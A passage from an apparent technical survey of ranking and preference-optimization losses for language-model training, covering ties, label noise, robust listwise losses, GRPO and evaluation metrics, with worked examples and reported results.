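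The number of ties also depends on which model judges the pairs. Liu and colleagues used the same question to have Llama 3 and Qwen2 judge the same 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 labeled 847 of them as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553.

Repeated ratings, such as those in PRISM, can guide the threshold for human scores. For reward model scores, a developer can instead train several models on the same data and measure how much their scores vary. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with ten reward models. In one pair, both replies to a request for a running routine ask what kind of running or program the user wants. The average gap between their scores was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. For two answers about *Oliver Twist*, the average gap was zero and the standard deviation was 0.36, so the right threshold may differ from prompt to prompt.

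### Chains of ties

A threshold on the gap can produce a chain in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This happens in the four-response example with a threshold of 1.45, because the gaps are 0.1 between A and B, 1.4 between B and C, and 1.5 between A and C. Longer lists produce chains at much smaller thresholds. With 64 responses and an average gap of 0.07 between neighbors, a threshold of 0.1 would link long stretches of the list.

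GraphDPO's classes can't represent a chain, because responses in the same class must all be tied. Merging A, B and C into one class discards A's win over C. All three are then compared only with D, and the pushes before averaging are 0.46 on A, 0.44 on B and 0.51 on C. C gets the strongest push because it is the least probable of the three, even though its reward score is 1.5 below A's.

Fixed class boundaries, such as those produced by rounding, avoid chains, but a boundary at 1.95 would put A above B again.

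A third option is to drop the classes and compare exactly the pairs whose gap exceeds the threshold. GraphDPO's loss still works, since it needs only a list of the responses that each response beats. With a threshold of 1.45, A beats C and D, while B and C each beat only D. The pushes become 0.63 on A, 0.44 on B, 0.21 on C and −1.27 on D. A and B are no longer compared directly, but A still gets a stronger push because it beats one more response.

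*Beyond Pairs* also suggests giving uncertain comparisons a weight between 0 and 1, so that B could count only slightly in A's comparison set. This would replace the sharp threshold with a gradual transition. The paper does not test partial weights or comparisons without classes.

Chains are less of a problem for the Rao-Kupper model, because it treats each pair separately and assigns ties a probability. If the data contain only the chain's three labels and $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is lowest when A leads B by 0.67 and B leads C by 0.67. The two ties pull neighboring responses together, while A's win pushes A and C apart.

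## Allowing for error in the whole ranking

Tie-aware losses need a label or a threshold that marks responses as tied. A developer who has neither can keep the strict ranking and build the chance of error into the loss. The simplest methods assume a fixed share of pairs has the wrong winner. A method from July 2026 extends this idea to whole rankings.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

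Label smoothing trains on each pair in both directions, with most of the weight on the labeled order. The DPO version is known as conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. If $d$ is the labeled winner's lead in implicit reward and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of reversed labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

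Apart from the factor $\beta$, DPO pushes the winner up relative to the loser by $\sigma(-d)$, and cDPO by $\sigma(-d)-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the push reaches zero at a lead of $\log 9\approx2.2$, and beyond that the loss pulls the two responses back together. A forced order therefore can't widen the lead without limit. But the limit is the same for every pair, and a lead of 2.2 implies a 90 percent chance of winning, whereas A should beat B only 52.5 percent of the time in the four-response example.

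Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the loss, because its average over random label flips differs from DPO's loss on the correct labels. Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the loss on the reversed pair instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate, the average equals DPO's loss on the correct labels. rDPO's push is $\sigma(-d)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 0.125 more than DPO's push, and it never falls below 0.125 however far ahead the winner is. So rDPO trains harder than DPO on every label, right or wrong, and relies on most labels being right.

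The table gives the lead that minimizes each loss for pairs like those in the example, assuming people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. DPO's loss is lowest when the lead equals the true gap.

| Share of labels for the better response | True gap | Best lead, cDPO | Best lead, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 81.8% | 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.16 |
| 95.3% | 3.0 | 1.83 | No limit |
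| 100% | Unknown | 2.20 | No limit |

rDPO overshoots because these labels contain no random flips, only the disagreement that Bradley-Terry already expects. If someone had also flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, rDPO would recover the true gaps. In the last row, which describes pairs that a reward model always sorts the same way, cDPO limits the damage and rDPO adds to it.

Applying the same correction to SLiC's hinge loss removes its main protection against forced orders. The ordinary hinge loss is flat beyond the margin, but the corrected version keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart.

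Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40 percent of the labels and trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.90 with the reference-based hinge loss that later papers call SLiC, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. But they had first discarded every pair with a reward gap of 0.1 or less, so the experiment tests random errors on fairly clear pairs.

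The experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where the true error rate is unknown, used $\varepsilon=0.1$. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rDPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for DPO and 39.2 percent for cDPO.

rDPO's correction is unbiased, but in the paper's theoretical analysis it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 10 percent and 25 times as much at 40 percent.

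### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss resists random flips without an estimate of the error rate. Its values at any lead $d$ and at $-d$ add up to a constant $K$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, the average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon K$$

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but they do not change which model minimizes it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called SymPO. Its losses include the sigmoid loss, $\ell(d)=\sigma(-d)$, and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a lead of −1 to 0 at a lead of 1.

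The sigmoid loss reduces the effect of labeling errors because its gradient is small when the model scores the labeled winner far below the loser. If the winner trails by 3, the gradient's magnitude is 0.05, compared with 0.95 for DPO. The sigmoid loss has its largest gradient, 0.25, on pairs the model scores equally.

The sigmoid loss is not well suited to near-ties. Whenever more than half of the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, so the target is an unlimited lead whether the majority is 52.5 percent or 95.3 percent. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve the order of the responses but do not recover the size of the gaps.

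They first tested the losses on pairs of images of handwritten digits, where the digits determine the reward. With no flipped labels, the reward model picked the larger digit 89.8 percent of the time when trained with the logistic loss and 91.2 percent of the time with the sigmoid loss. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the figures were 58.3 and 68.8 percent.

The second test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. The comparison also included the loss from *ROPO* (2024), which mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's response to a reference response on UltraFeedback.

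| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 55.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 60.7% |

Performance dropped by 2.6 points with the sigmoid loss and by 4.8 with DPO as added label flips rose from zero to 40 percent. But the sigmoid loss was already 3.0 points ahead with no added flips, which is more than half of its lead at 40 percent. Either the original labels were already noisy, or the loss has some other advantage.

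rDPO did no better than DPO here, although the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Its perfect score on film reviews may therefore not carry over to harder tasks. On the Helpful and Harmless data, the differences were smaller, with 82.1 percent for the sigmoid loss and 79.6 percent for DPO at the highest noise level. Each figure averages ten rounds of sampled responses, and the significance tests cover only that variation, not differences between training runs.

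The theory behind SymPO assumes unlimited data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyze losses including DPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps.

### From pairs to rankings

Chowdhury and colleagues also derived an unbiased correction for the Plackett-Luce loss. It requires computing the loss for every possible ranking, which means 24 rankings for four responses and 40,320 for eight. It also assumes that all wrong rankings are equally likely. That is far from true in the example, where the reward scores give the order with A and B swapped a probability of 26.7 percent and the fully reversed order a probability of 0.1 percent.

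*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* avoids both the sum and the assumption about which errors are likely. It starts with all the probability on the ranking in the data, then considers every way of moving up to a share $\rho$ of it to other rankings. Training minimizes the average loss in the worst of these cases. Because the Plackett-Luce loss of each ranking is fixed for a given model, the worst case moves the whole share to the single ranking with the highest loss:

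$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ runs over all possible rankings.

Finding the maximum looks expensive, but the worst ranking is always the model's own scores sorted from lowest to highest. The Plackett-Luce loss of a ranking can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{s_j}$$

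where $s_k$ is the model's score for the response at rank $k$. The first sum is the same for every order, so only the second matters. It contains one term for each stage, based on the responses still available at that stage.

Swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes only one term of the loss, the one for the stage at which the first has gone and the second remains, because every other stage contains either both or neither. That term is larger when the remaining response has the higher score, so the swap raises the loss whenever a higher-scoring response stands directly ahead of a lower-scoring one. Repeating such swaps until none are left puts the scores in ascending order. This order gives the highest loss, so it can be found with a single sort instead of a search through all $n!$ rankings.

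### The correction in the four-response example

With the mean log-probabilities as scores, the ascending order is C, D, A, B. Its three stages have losses of 1.53, 1.24 and 0.74, which total 3.51. The observed ranking has a loss of 2.97. At $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is $0.95\times2.97+0.05\times3.51=3.00$. The table shows the pushes.

| Response | Ordinary loss | Worst ranking | Robust loss, $\rho=0.05$ |
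|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.74 | −0.08 | +0.70 |
| B | +0.31 | −1.19 | +0.24 |
| C | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.04 |
| D | −1.05 | +0.48 | −0.97 |

The correction slightly strengthens the push that raises A relative to B, from 0.42 under the ordinary loss to 0.46 under the robust loss. The model currently scores B higher, so the worst ranking for it has A ahead, just as the data does. If the model gave A a mean log-probability of −1.00 and B −1.10, the worst ranking would put B first, and the correction would reduce the push from 0.35 to 0.27. The correction therefore limits the model's confidence in a forced order once it ranks the pair that way, but does not weaken the push when it ranks them the other way.

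With only two responses, the robust loss is cDPO with $\varepsilon=\rho$ when the model agrees with the label, and ordinary DPO when it does not. At $\rho=0.05$, the loss on a consistently labeled pair is lowest when the lead is 2.94, which implies a 95 percent chance of winning. This is a very loose limit for a near-tie, where the chance should be close to 50 percent.

Conflicting labels produce a better result. The correction has a kink where the two scores are equal, which can keep a close pair's scores equal. At $\rho=0.05$, the best lead is zero if the majority is below 52.6 percent, which corresponds to a true gap of about 0.105. A and B fall just inside this limit. For true gaps of 1.5 and 3.0, the best leads are 1.25 and 2.25. The method can therefore turn a near-tie into a tie without any tie labels, but only if similar pairs elsewhere in the data have the opposite order.

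### Swapped neighbors and wrong winners

The researchers tested the loss on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, by corrupting a share of the training rankings. To imitate errors on near-ties, they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. To imitate a more serious error, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They compared the trained models' rankings of new lists with the uncorrupted rankings, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

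| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Closest pair swapped in 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong winner in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong winner in 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

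Swapping the closest pair does little harm. If the order of that pair were pure chance, about half of the lists would have it wrong, so the 40 percent setting comes nearest to the effect of forced orders in practice. In that setting, τ under the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss drops from 0.362 to 0.348, so the model orders 67.4 percent of pairs correctly instead of 68.1 percent. Even reversing the closest pair in every list lowers the share only to 66.1 percent. Some of these swaps may not be errors, since UltraFeedback contains many responses with equal scores.

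Putting a wrong winner in every list lowers τ to 0.103, which means about 55 percent of pairs are ordered correctly. The paper attributes this to the Plackett-Luce loss, whose early stages compare the most responses. But DPO has no stages, and its τ fell further, to 0.039. The two kinds of corruption also differ in severity. Swapping neighbors misorders one pair with a small gap, while moving the last response to the top misorders three pairs, some with large gaps.

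Two other robust versions of DPO did worse than plain DPO when every list had a wrong winner, with τ at −0.056 and −0.016. Both guard against changes in the data by giving more weight to pairs with a high loss, and mislabeled pairs often have a high loss.

The next table shows how much the robust loss at $\rho=0.05$ changed τ relative to the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss in four models.

| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
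|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | −0.012 | −0.015 | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% | +0.006 | +0.008 | +0.041 | +0.002 |
| Closest pair swapped in 100% | +0.018 | +0.005 | +0.015 | Not reported |
| Wrong winner in 40% | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| Wrong winner in 100% | +0.035 | +0.043 | +0.031 | Not reported |

All seven results with swapped pairs are gains, so the effect may well be real, but most of the gains are very small. The paper's experimental appendices give neither the number of training runs nor any error margins, but they do give a rough idea of the noise. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on uncorrupted rankings using the robust loss with $\rho=0.10$, has a τ of 0.284 in the main results and 0.261 in an appendix. This difference of 0.023 exceeds six of the seven gains.

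The first row matters most to a developer who doesn't know how noisy the data is. UltraFeedback's rankings already put many nearly equal responses in a strict order, yet the correction lowered τ for every model on these rankings. The test is slightly unfair to the correction, because the evaluation rankings also contain forced orders, and a model that reproduces them scores higher. On RewardBench, a separate test of whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones, Qwen3-0.6B scored 62.6 with the robust loss and 61.2 with the ordinary loss, while Qwen3-8B scored 62.0 with both.

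The value of $\rho$ has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.10 the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in four of the seven settings with swapped pairs. With Qwen3-0.6B and swaps in 40 percent of the lists, τ was 0.268 without the correction, 0.274 at $\rho=0.05$, 0.247 at 0.20 and 0.103 at 0.50.

### Two or four candidates in online training

In a second experiment, the model being trained wrote its own candidates for each prompt, and a fixed reward model ranked them. Four candidates give more comparisons than two, but the reward model must make finer distinctions to rank them. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows how often the trained model won outright and how much its average reward exceeded the SFT model's.

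| Candidates and correction | Qwen3-0.6B, wins | Qwen3-0.6B, reward gain | Qwen3-8B, wins | Qwen3-8B, reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, none | 7.8% | 252.5 | 25.0% | 482.1 |
| Four, none | 5.9% | 261.5 | 23.8% | 467.0 |
| Two, $\rho=0.02$ | 10.2% | 333.0 | 25.0% | 407.4 |
| Four, $\rho=0.02$ | 10.5% | 350.1 | 24.2% | 426.7 |
| Two, $\rho=0.05$ | 7.1% | 189.4 | 27.7% | 584.6 |
| Four, $\rho=0.05$ | 9.4% | 341.3 | 28.9% | 610.7 |

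Without the correction, using four candidates was not consistently better than using two. With four, the reward gain was slightly higher for the small model and slightly lower for the large one, and both models won fewer comparisons. This fits earlier evidence from SLiC-HF and PRO that longer lists of similar responses add little.

The paper concludes that the correction makes longer lists more reliable. Each model achieved its best win rate with four candidates and the correction, but using two candidates with the same $\rho$ came within 0.3 points of that rate for the small model and 1.2 points for the large one. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on longer lists, and the correction may help for a more general reason, such as keeping the model from becoming overconfident.

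The best $\rho$ also differed between the models. For Qwen3-8B with four candidates, a $\rho$ of 0.02 gave a lower reward than no correction, while 0.05 gave the highest. The win rates appear to be computed on about 256 prompts. If so, the difference between 23.8 and 28.9 percent is only 13 prompts, and choosing the best of several settings on the same prompts would exaggerate that difference.

### Matching the error rate to the gap

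None of the losses above distinguishes a near-tie from a clear pair. cDPO and rDPO assume the same error rate for both, and the robust Plackett-Luce loss uses the same $\rho$ for every list. Its worst ranking in the example puts C and D ahead of A and B. Few scorers would make that error, and the likely mistake is swapping A and B. Nishimori and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theory, since annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses than distinct ones.

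In cDPO, the remedy would be to give each pair its own $\varepsilon$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with a reward gap of $g$ has a $\sigma(-g)$ chance of a reversed label, which is 47.5 percent for A and B and 4.7 percent for A and D. If $\varepsilon$ is set to this chance for each pair, the best lead equals the reward gap, even if the data contains only one label for the pair. At the first step, the push is 0.02 on A and B and 0.45 on A and D, compared with 0.50 on both in ordinary DPO.

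The same idea works for a ranking. Training with a weight of 52.5 percent on the order A, B, C, D and 47.5 percent on B, A, C, D would push A up by 0.56 and B by 0.50. The robust loss pushes them up by 0.70 and 0.24. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* leaves data-adaptive values of $\rho$ and other sets of possible rankings to future work.

Error rates based on reward gaps inherit the scorer's errors, just as gap-based weights do. *RE-PO* instead estimates during training how likely each label is to be correct, without assuming that all labels are equally reliable.

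## Choosing a loss and checking the trained model

The choice of loss depends mostly on how many responses each prompt has, whether they come with scores or only a ranking, and whether the ranking records ties. It also depends on whether training can use a reference model.

### Matching the loss to the data

With two responses per prompt, PRO and DPO both apply a logistic loss to a single pair, so the choice is mainly between a logistic loss and a hinge loss. The logistic loss suits labels from many people, because how often they disagree indicates how large the quality gap is. If a single reward model supplied the labels, a hinge loss or cDPO is safer because both limit how far training raises the preferred response's score above the other's. This advice is based on the shape of the losses, not on a direct experiment.

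Longer lists usually help if the added responses differ in quality. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained Mistral-7B on lists of eight responses. DPO on only the best and worst response won 67.4 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, averaged over four tests. Comparing the best response with each of the others raised this to 79.2 percent, and comparing all pairs gave 78.3 percent. The extra pairs, which come from further down the list where near-ties are most common, did not raise the average. With the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, adding them improved results on two tests and worsened them on the other two.

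Lists can also contain information that separate pairs lack. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying groups of annotators with different tastes requires rankings of at least three responses.

A developer with numerical scores can drop close comparisons or give them less weight. Among the weighting schemes, LiPO's weights have the best evidence behind them, because they beat equal weights in a controlled test. Filtering is simpler and works with any loss, though its clearest gains came from an experiment in which the filter used the true gaps between responses. If the developer has only a ranking, there are no gaps to filter on, but the developer can assume a small error rate, as cDPO and the robust Plackett-Luce loss do, or train only on the top of the ranking.

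If the data records ties, skipping those comparisons is the simplest way to handle them. A Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss makes sense if training should also keep the tied responses at their original relative probabilities, but it adds a tie parameter that the developer has to set.

In offline training, the reference model does not have to stay in memory. The responses do not change, so the developer can run the reference model over them once and store one log-probability per response. Where even that is impractical, SimPO has stronger recent results than RRHF or SLiC-HF. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the three losses, and SimPO did best on all their tests.

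### Ranked-choice modeling

Tang and Feng's own framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), uses choice models from economics, which predict the product a customer will pick from a set. In RCPO, an evaluator sees $n$ responses and ranks the best $k$. Any model that gives the probability of this choice can supply a training loss.

One of the two choice models is Plackett-Luce, cut off after the first $k$ picks. The other, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses. Under it, the probability that the evaluator picks a response is $\phi$ times the probability for the response ranked just above it, where $\phi$ is a constant below 1. With $\phi=0.5$, Mallows-RMJ predicts that people would choose A from the four-response example 53 percent of the time and B 27 percent. The reward scores imply 46 and 42 percent under Plackett-Luce, so Mallows-RMJ describes the near-tie poorly.

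After smoothing, the Mallows-RMJ loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\phi(x)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(n-i)\,\sigma(s_{i+1}-s_i)+\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\sigma(s_j-s_k)\right]$$

where $s_i$ is DPO's implicit reward for the response ranked $i$-th. The value of $\phi$ differs between prompts, and Tang and Feng estimate it from the entropy of the model's predictions, so prompts with more settled preferences count for more. With two responses, this is the sigmoid loss from SymPO with a weight for each prompt.

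With four responses and $k=2$, the comparison of A and B gets three of the five units of weight. At the first step, apart from the constants, the loss pushes A up by 0.75 and the other three down by 0.25 each, so it treats B exactly like D. These pushes are the same for every $k$, because each extra comparison that pushes a response up also pushes the one below it down.

For each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Tang and Feng sampled five responses from the model being trained and ranked them with a reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, which has 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained Llama model's answer over a GPT-4 model's. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge except in the last column.

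| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.76% | 24.40% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| RRHF | 31.04% | 25.36% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 31.04% | 25.36% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| SimPO | 44.15% | 38.84% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.02% | 38.47% | 29.6% | Not reported |
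| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Mallows-RMJ on the top two responses leads DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 after adjusting for length. Much of its advantage therefore probably comes from longer answers. Its lead on Arena-Hard disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. Results on two other models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, DPO scored 58.0 percent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and Mallows-RMJ scored 55.6 percent. The paper's main comparison is with IPO, because it classifies DPO and SimPO as special cases of RCPO.

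The results for RRHF and SLiC-HF call for some caution because their AlpacaEval figures are identical, including the standard errors, and the paper does not explain why. Both methods also appear to have been trained on only the best and worst responses, although RRHF was designed for lists. The plot of sensitivity to $\beta$ covers only Mallows-RMJ, so it does not show whether the other methods would have gained as much from tuning.

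In Tang and Feng's experiment, DPO on all pairs did worse than DPO on only the best and worst responses, whereas with Mistral-7B it did better. One possible reason is that Tang and Feng's lists contained more near-ties, since their responses all came from one model, while the Mistral lists mixed several sources. Another possible reason is overfitting, since their implementation turned each list into seven separate pairs and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. The InstructGPT reward model overfitted in a similar way when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled its training pairs.

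Ranking more than the top two responses brought no clear benefit. For $k$ from 1 to 4, the AlpacaEval scores were 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1 percent, with standard errors of 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and so add noise. The scores fit this explanation but are too close together to establish it.

### Optimizing a measure of ranking quality

Zhao, Wang and Yin proposed ordinal preference optimization (OPO), later renamed permutative preference alignment. OPO trains directly on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is DCG divided by the highest value any order could achieve, whereas LiPO uses DCG only to set weights.

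NDCG depends on a sort, which has no useful gradient, so OPO replaces the sort with a table giving the probability of each response being in each position. A temperature controls how closely the table approximates a real sort, and rescaling makes each response's probabilities add up to 1.

Misordering a near-tie lowers NDCG only slightly if the labels are close. With the labels from the LiPO example, the model's order B, A, D, C has an NDCG of 0.983. Swapping A and B into the labeled order would add 0.006, and swapping C and D would add 0.011, even though mistakes at the top of the list normally lower NDCG more.

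The experiments used lists of eight responses chosen from nine candidates, four from UltraFeedback and five from a Llama 3 model. Each list contained the two responses with the highest reward-model scores, the two with the lowest, and four others. These are Mistral-7B's average win rates against the SFT model over the same four tests.

| Loss | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 67.38% |
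| DPO, all pairs | 78.25% |
| Hinge relative to a reference model | 79.28% |
| Plackett-Luce | 79.35% |
| LiPO's weights | 80.71% |
| OPO | 80.85% |

The choice of loss matters much less here than the number of responses. OPO scores 0.14 points higher than LiPO's weights, and one of the four tests, MT-Bench, has only 80 questions. The researchers tuned the methods fairly evenly, searching four values of $\beta$ for a broad set of them on the smaller model, though they also tuned OPO's temperature.

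A closer approximation of NDCG tended to make the trained model worse. Zhao, Wang and Yin suggest that strict sorting lowers the probability of good responses with similar labels. They also note that NDCG is flat wherever a small change in the scores leaves the order unchanged, so a closer approximation leaves more places without a gradient. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also trains on NDCG and reports that NDCG tracks human-preference win rates better than the objectives of existing methods do.

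### From ranking losses to GRPO

Recent papers mostly use RRHF, SLiC and PRO as baselines. Tang and Feng compare their method with RRHF and SLiC-HF, and *Beyond Pairs* compares GraphDPO with PRO. In their 2025 survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe all three as developed around the same time as DPO. Newer methods still use parts of them, such as the hinge relative to a reference model and the Plackett-Luce loss. Research papers contain little information about which losses companies use in their products.

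Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares several responses to one prompt, but uses reinforcement learning. The current model writes a group of responses, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

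In the four-response example, GRPO's advantages are 0.94 for A, 0.86 for B, −0.29 for C and −1.51 for D. A and B get almost the same advantage because GRPO uses their scores, not their rank order. This works less well when all the rewards in a group are close, because dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. For example, rewards of 2.00, 1.99, 1.98 and 1.97 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

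GRPO and the offline ranking losses also differ in the data they need. Raheja and Pochhi present a theorem that DPO and similar offline methods need data covering the responses of every possible policy to be sure of reaching the best one. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy, because the model can generate the missing responses itself. The drawback is that GRPO must generate text throughout training.

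### When acceptable responses become too improbable

A ranking loss can improve how a model ranks responses and still make the model worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this with school mathematics in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 GSM8K problems and had ChatGPT rate every solution from 1 to 10. They then trained LLaMA models either with SFT alone or with SFT plus a ranking loss.

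The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B. The middle column shows how often the model gave a correct solution a higher mean log-probability than an incorrect one, measured on new solutions to the training problems. Perplexity is computed with the model itself, so a higher value means the model assigns lower probability to correct solutions.

| Loss added to SFT | Test problems solved | Correct solution scored higher | Perplexity of correct solutions |
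|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| RRHF with constraint | 25.5% | 79.9% | 1.35 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| PRO with constraint | 25.8% | 80.3% | 1.45 |

RRHF made the model much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the model then solved only about a third as many problems. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss reduces the probability of lower-ranked solutions too much. These solutions came from a competent model, so even the wrong ones contain mostly sound language and many correct steps. Without a constraint, one model's output degenerated into repeated fragments of arithmetic.

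Their simplest remedy, the detached constraint, treats the worse response's score as a constant when computing the gradient. Training can then raise the better response's score but no longer directly lowers the worse one's. In the four-response example, RRHF's pushes of +1, −1, +1 and −1 become +1, 0, +1 and 0. The near-tie between A and B no longer pushes B down, but training still raises A's score until it reaches B's.

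The boundary constraint allows some downward pressure. In the version for rankings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left\{1+\sum_{i\succ j}\left[e^{p_j-p_i}+e^{2p_j^*-2b-p_i-p_j}\right]\right\}$$

where $p_j^*$ is the lowest mean log-probability among the responses that rank above $j$. The first exponential separates the pair, and the second pushes response $j$ back up once it falls more than $b$ below $p_j^*$. With $b=0.15$, a value the researchers often used, B's boundary in the example is −1.25. B is currently at −1.00, so the loss still pushes it down, but only as far as the boundary. The boundary is the same distance away for a near-tie as for a clear pair, so it limits the damage from a forced order without removing the cause.

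Four models trained with this loss solved an average of 29.9 percent of the problems, compared with 24.8 percent after SFT alone. Further SFT on the best sampled solutions raised the average to 29.0 percent, so most of the gain did not require a ranking loss.

The experiment also gives better evidence that PRO's temperature helps than the original ablation did. Removing the temperature lowered accuracy from 18.7 to 7.2 percent, even with an SFT loss. With the detached constraint, removing it made almost no difference (25.8 and 25.4 percent). The temperature seems to help mainly by reducing how strongly the loss pushes down lower-ranked responses.

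Reducing the weight of RRHF's ranking loss to a tenth raised accuracy from 7.5 to 18.8 percent, still below SFT alone. But these results come from 2023 models trained on a small math dataset, and Wang and colleagues did not test DPO. RRHF improved conversational responses without a constraint, so whether a constraint is needed probably depends on the task.

### Measurements that reveal trouble

The first thing to measure is whether the model ranks responses correctly on prompts outside the training data. The high figures in the mathematics experiment came from training problems. Models trained with RRHF or the Plackett-Luce loss ordered fewer than 70 percent of held-out pairs correctly.

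Overall accuracy mixes near-ties with clear pairs, so the developer should calculate accuracy separately for each range of reward gaps. Low accuracy on clear pairs means the model has not learned much. High accuracy on near-ties can also be a warning sign. If the model ranks near-ties the way the training scorer does but a second scorer ranks them differently, the model has probably learned the training scorer's quirks.

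Rank correlations have a similar problem. In the four-response example, the model orders the responses B, A, D, C, and Kendall's τ with the ranking A, B, C, D is 0.33. If training reversed only the near-tie, τ would double to 0.67. A version known as τ-b allows for ties:

$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{(n-t_1)(n-t_2)}}$$

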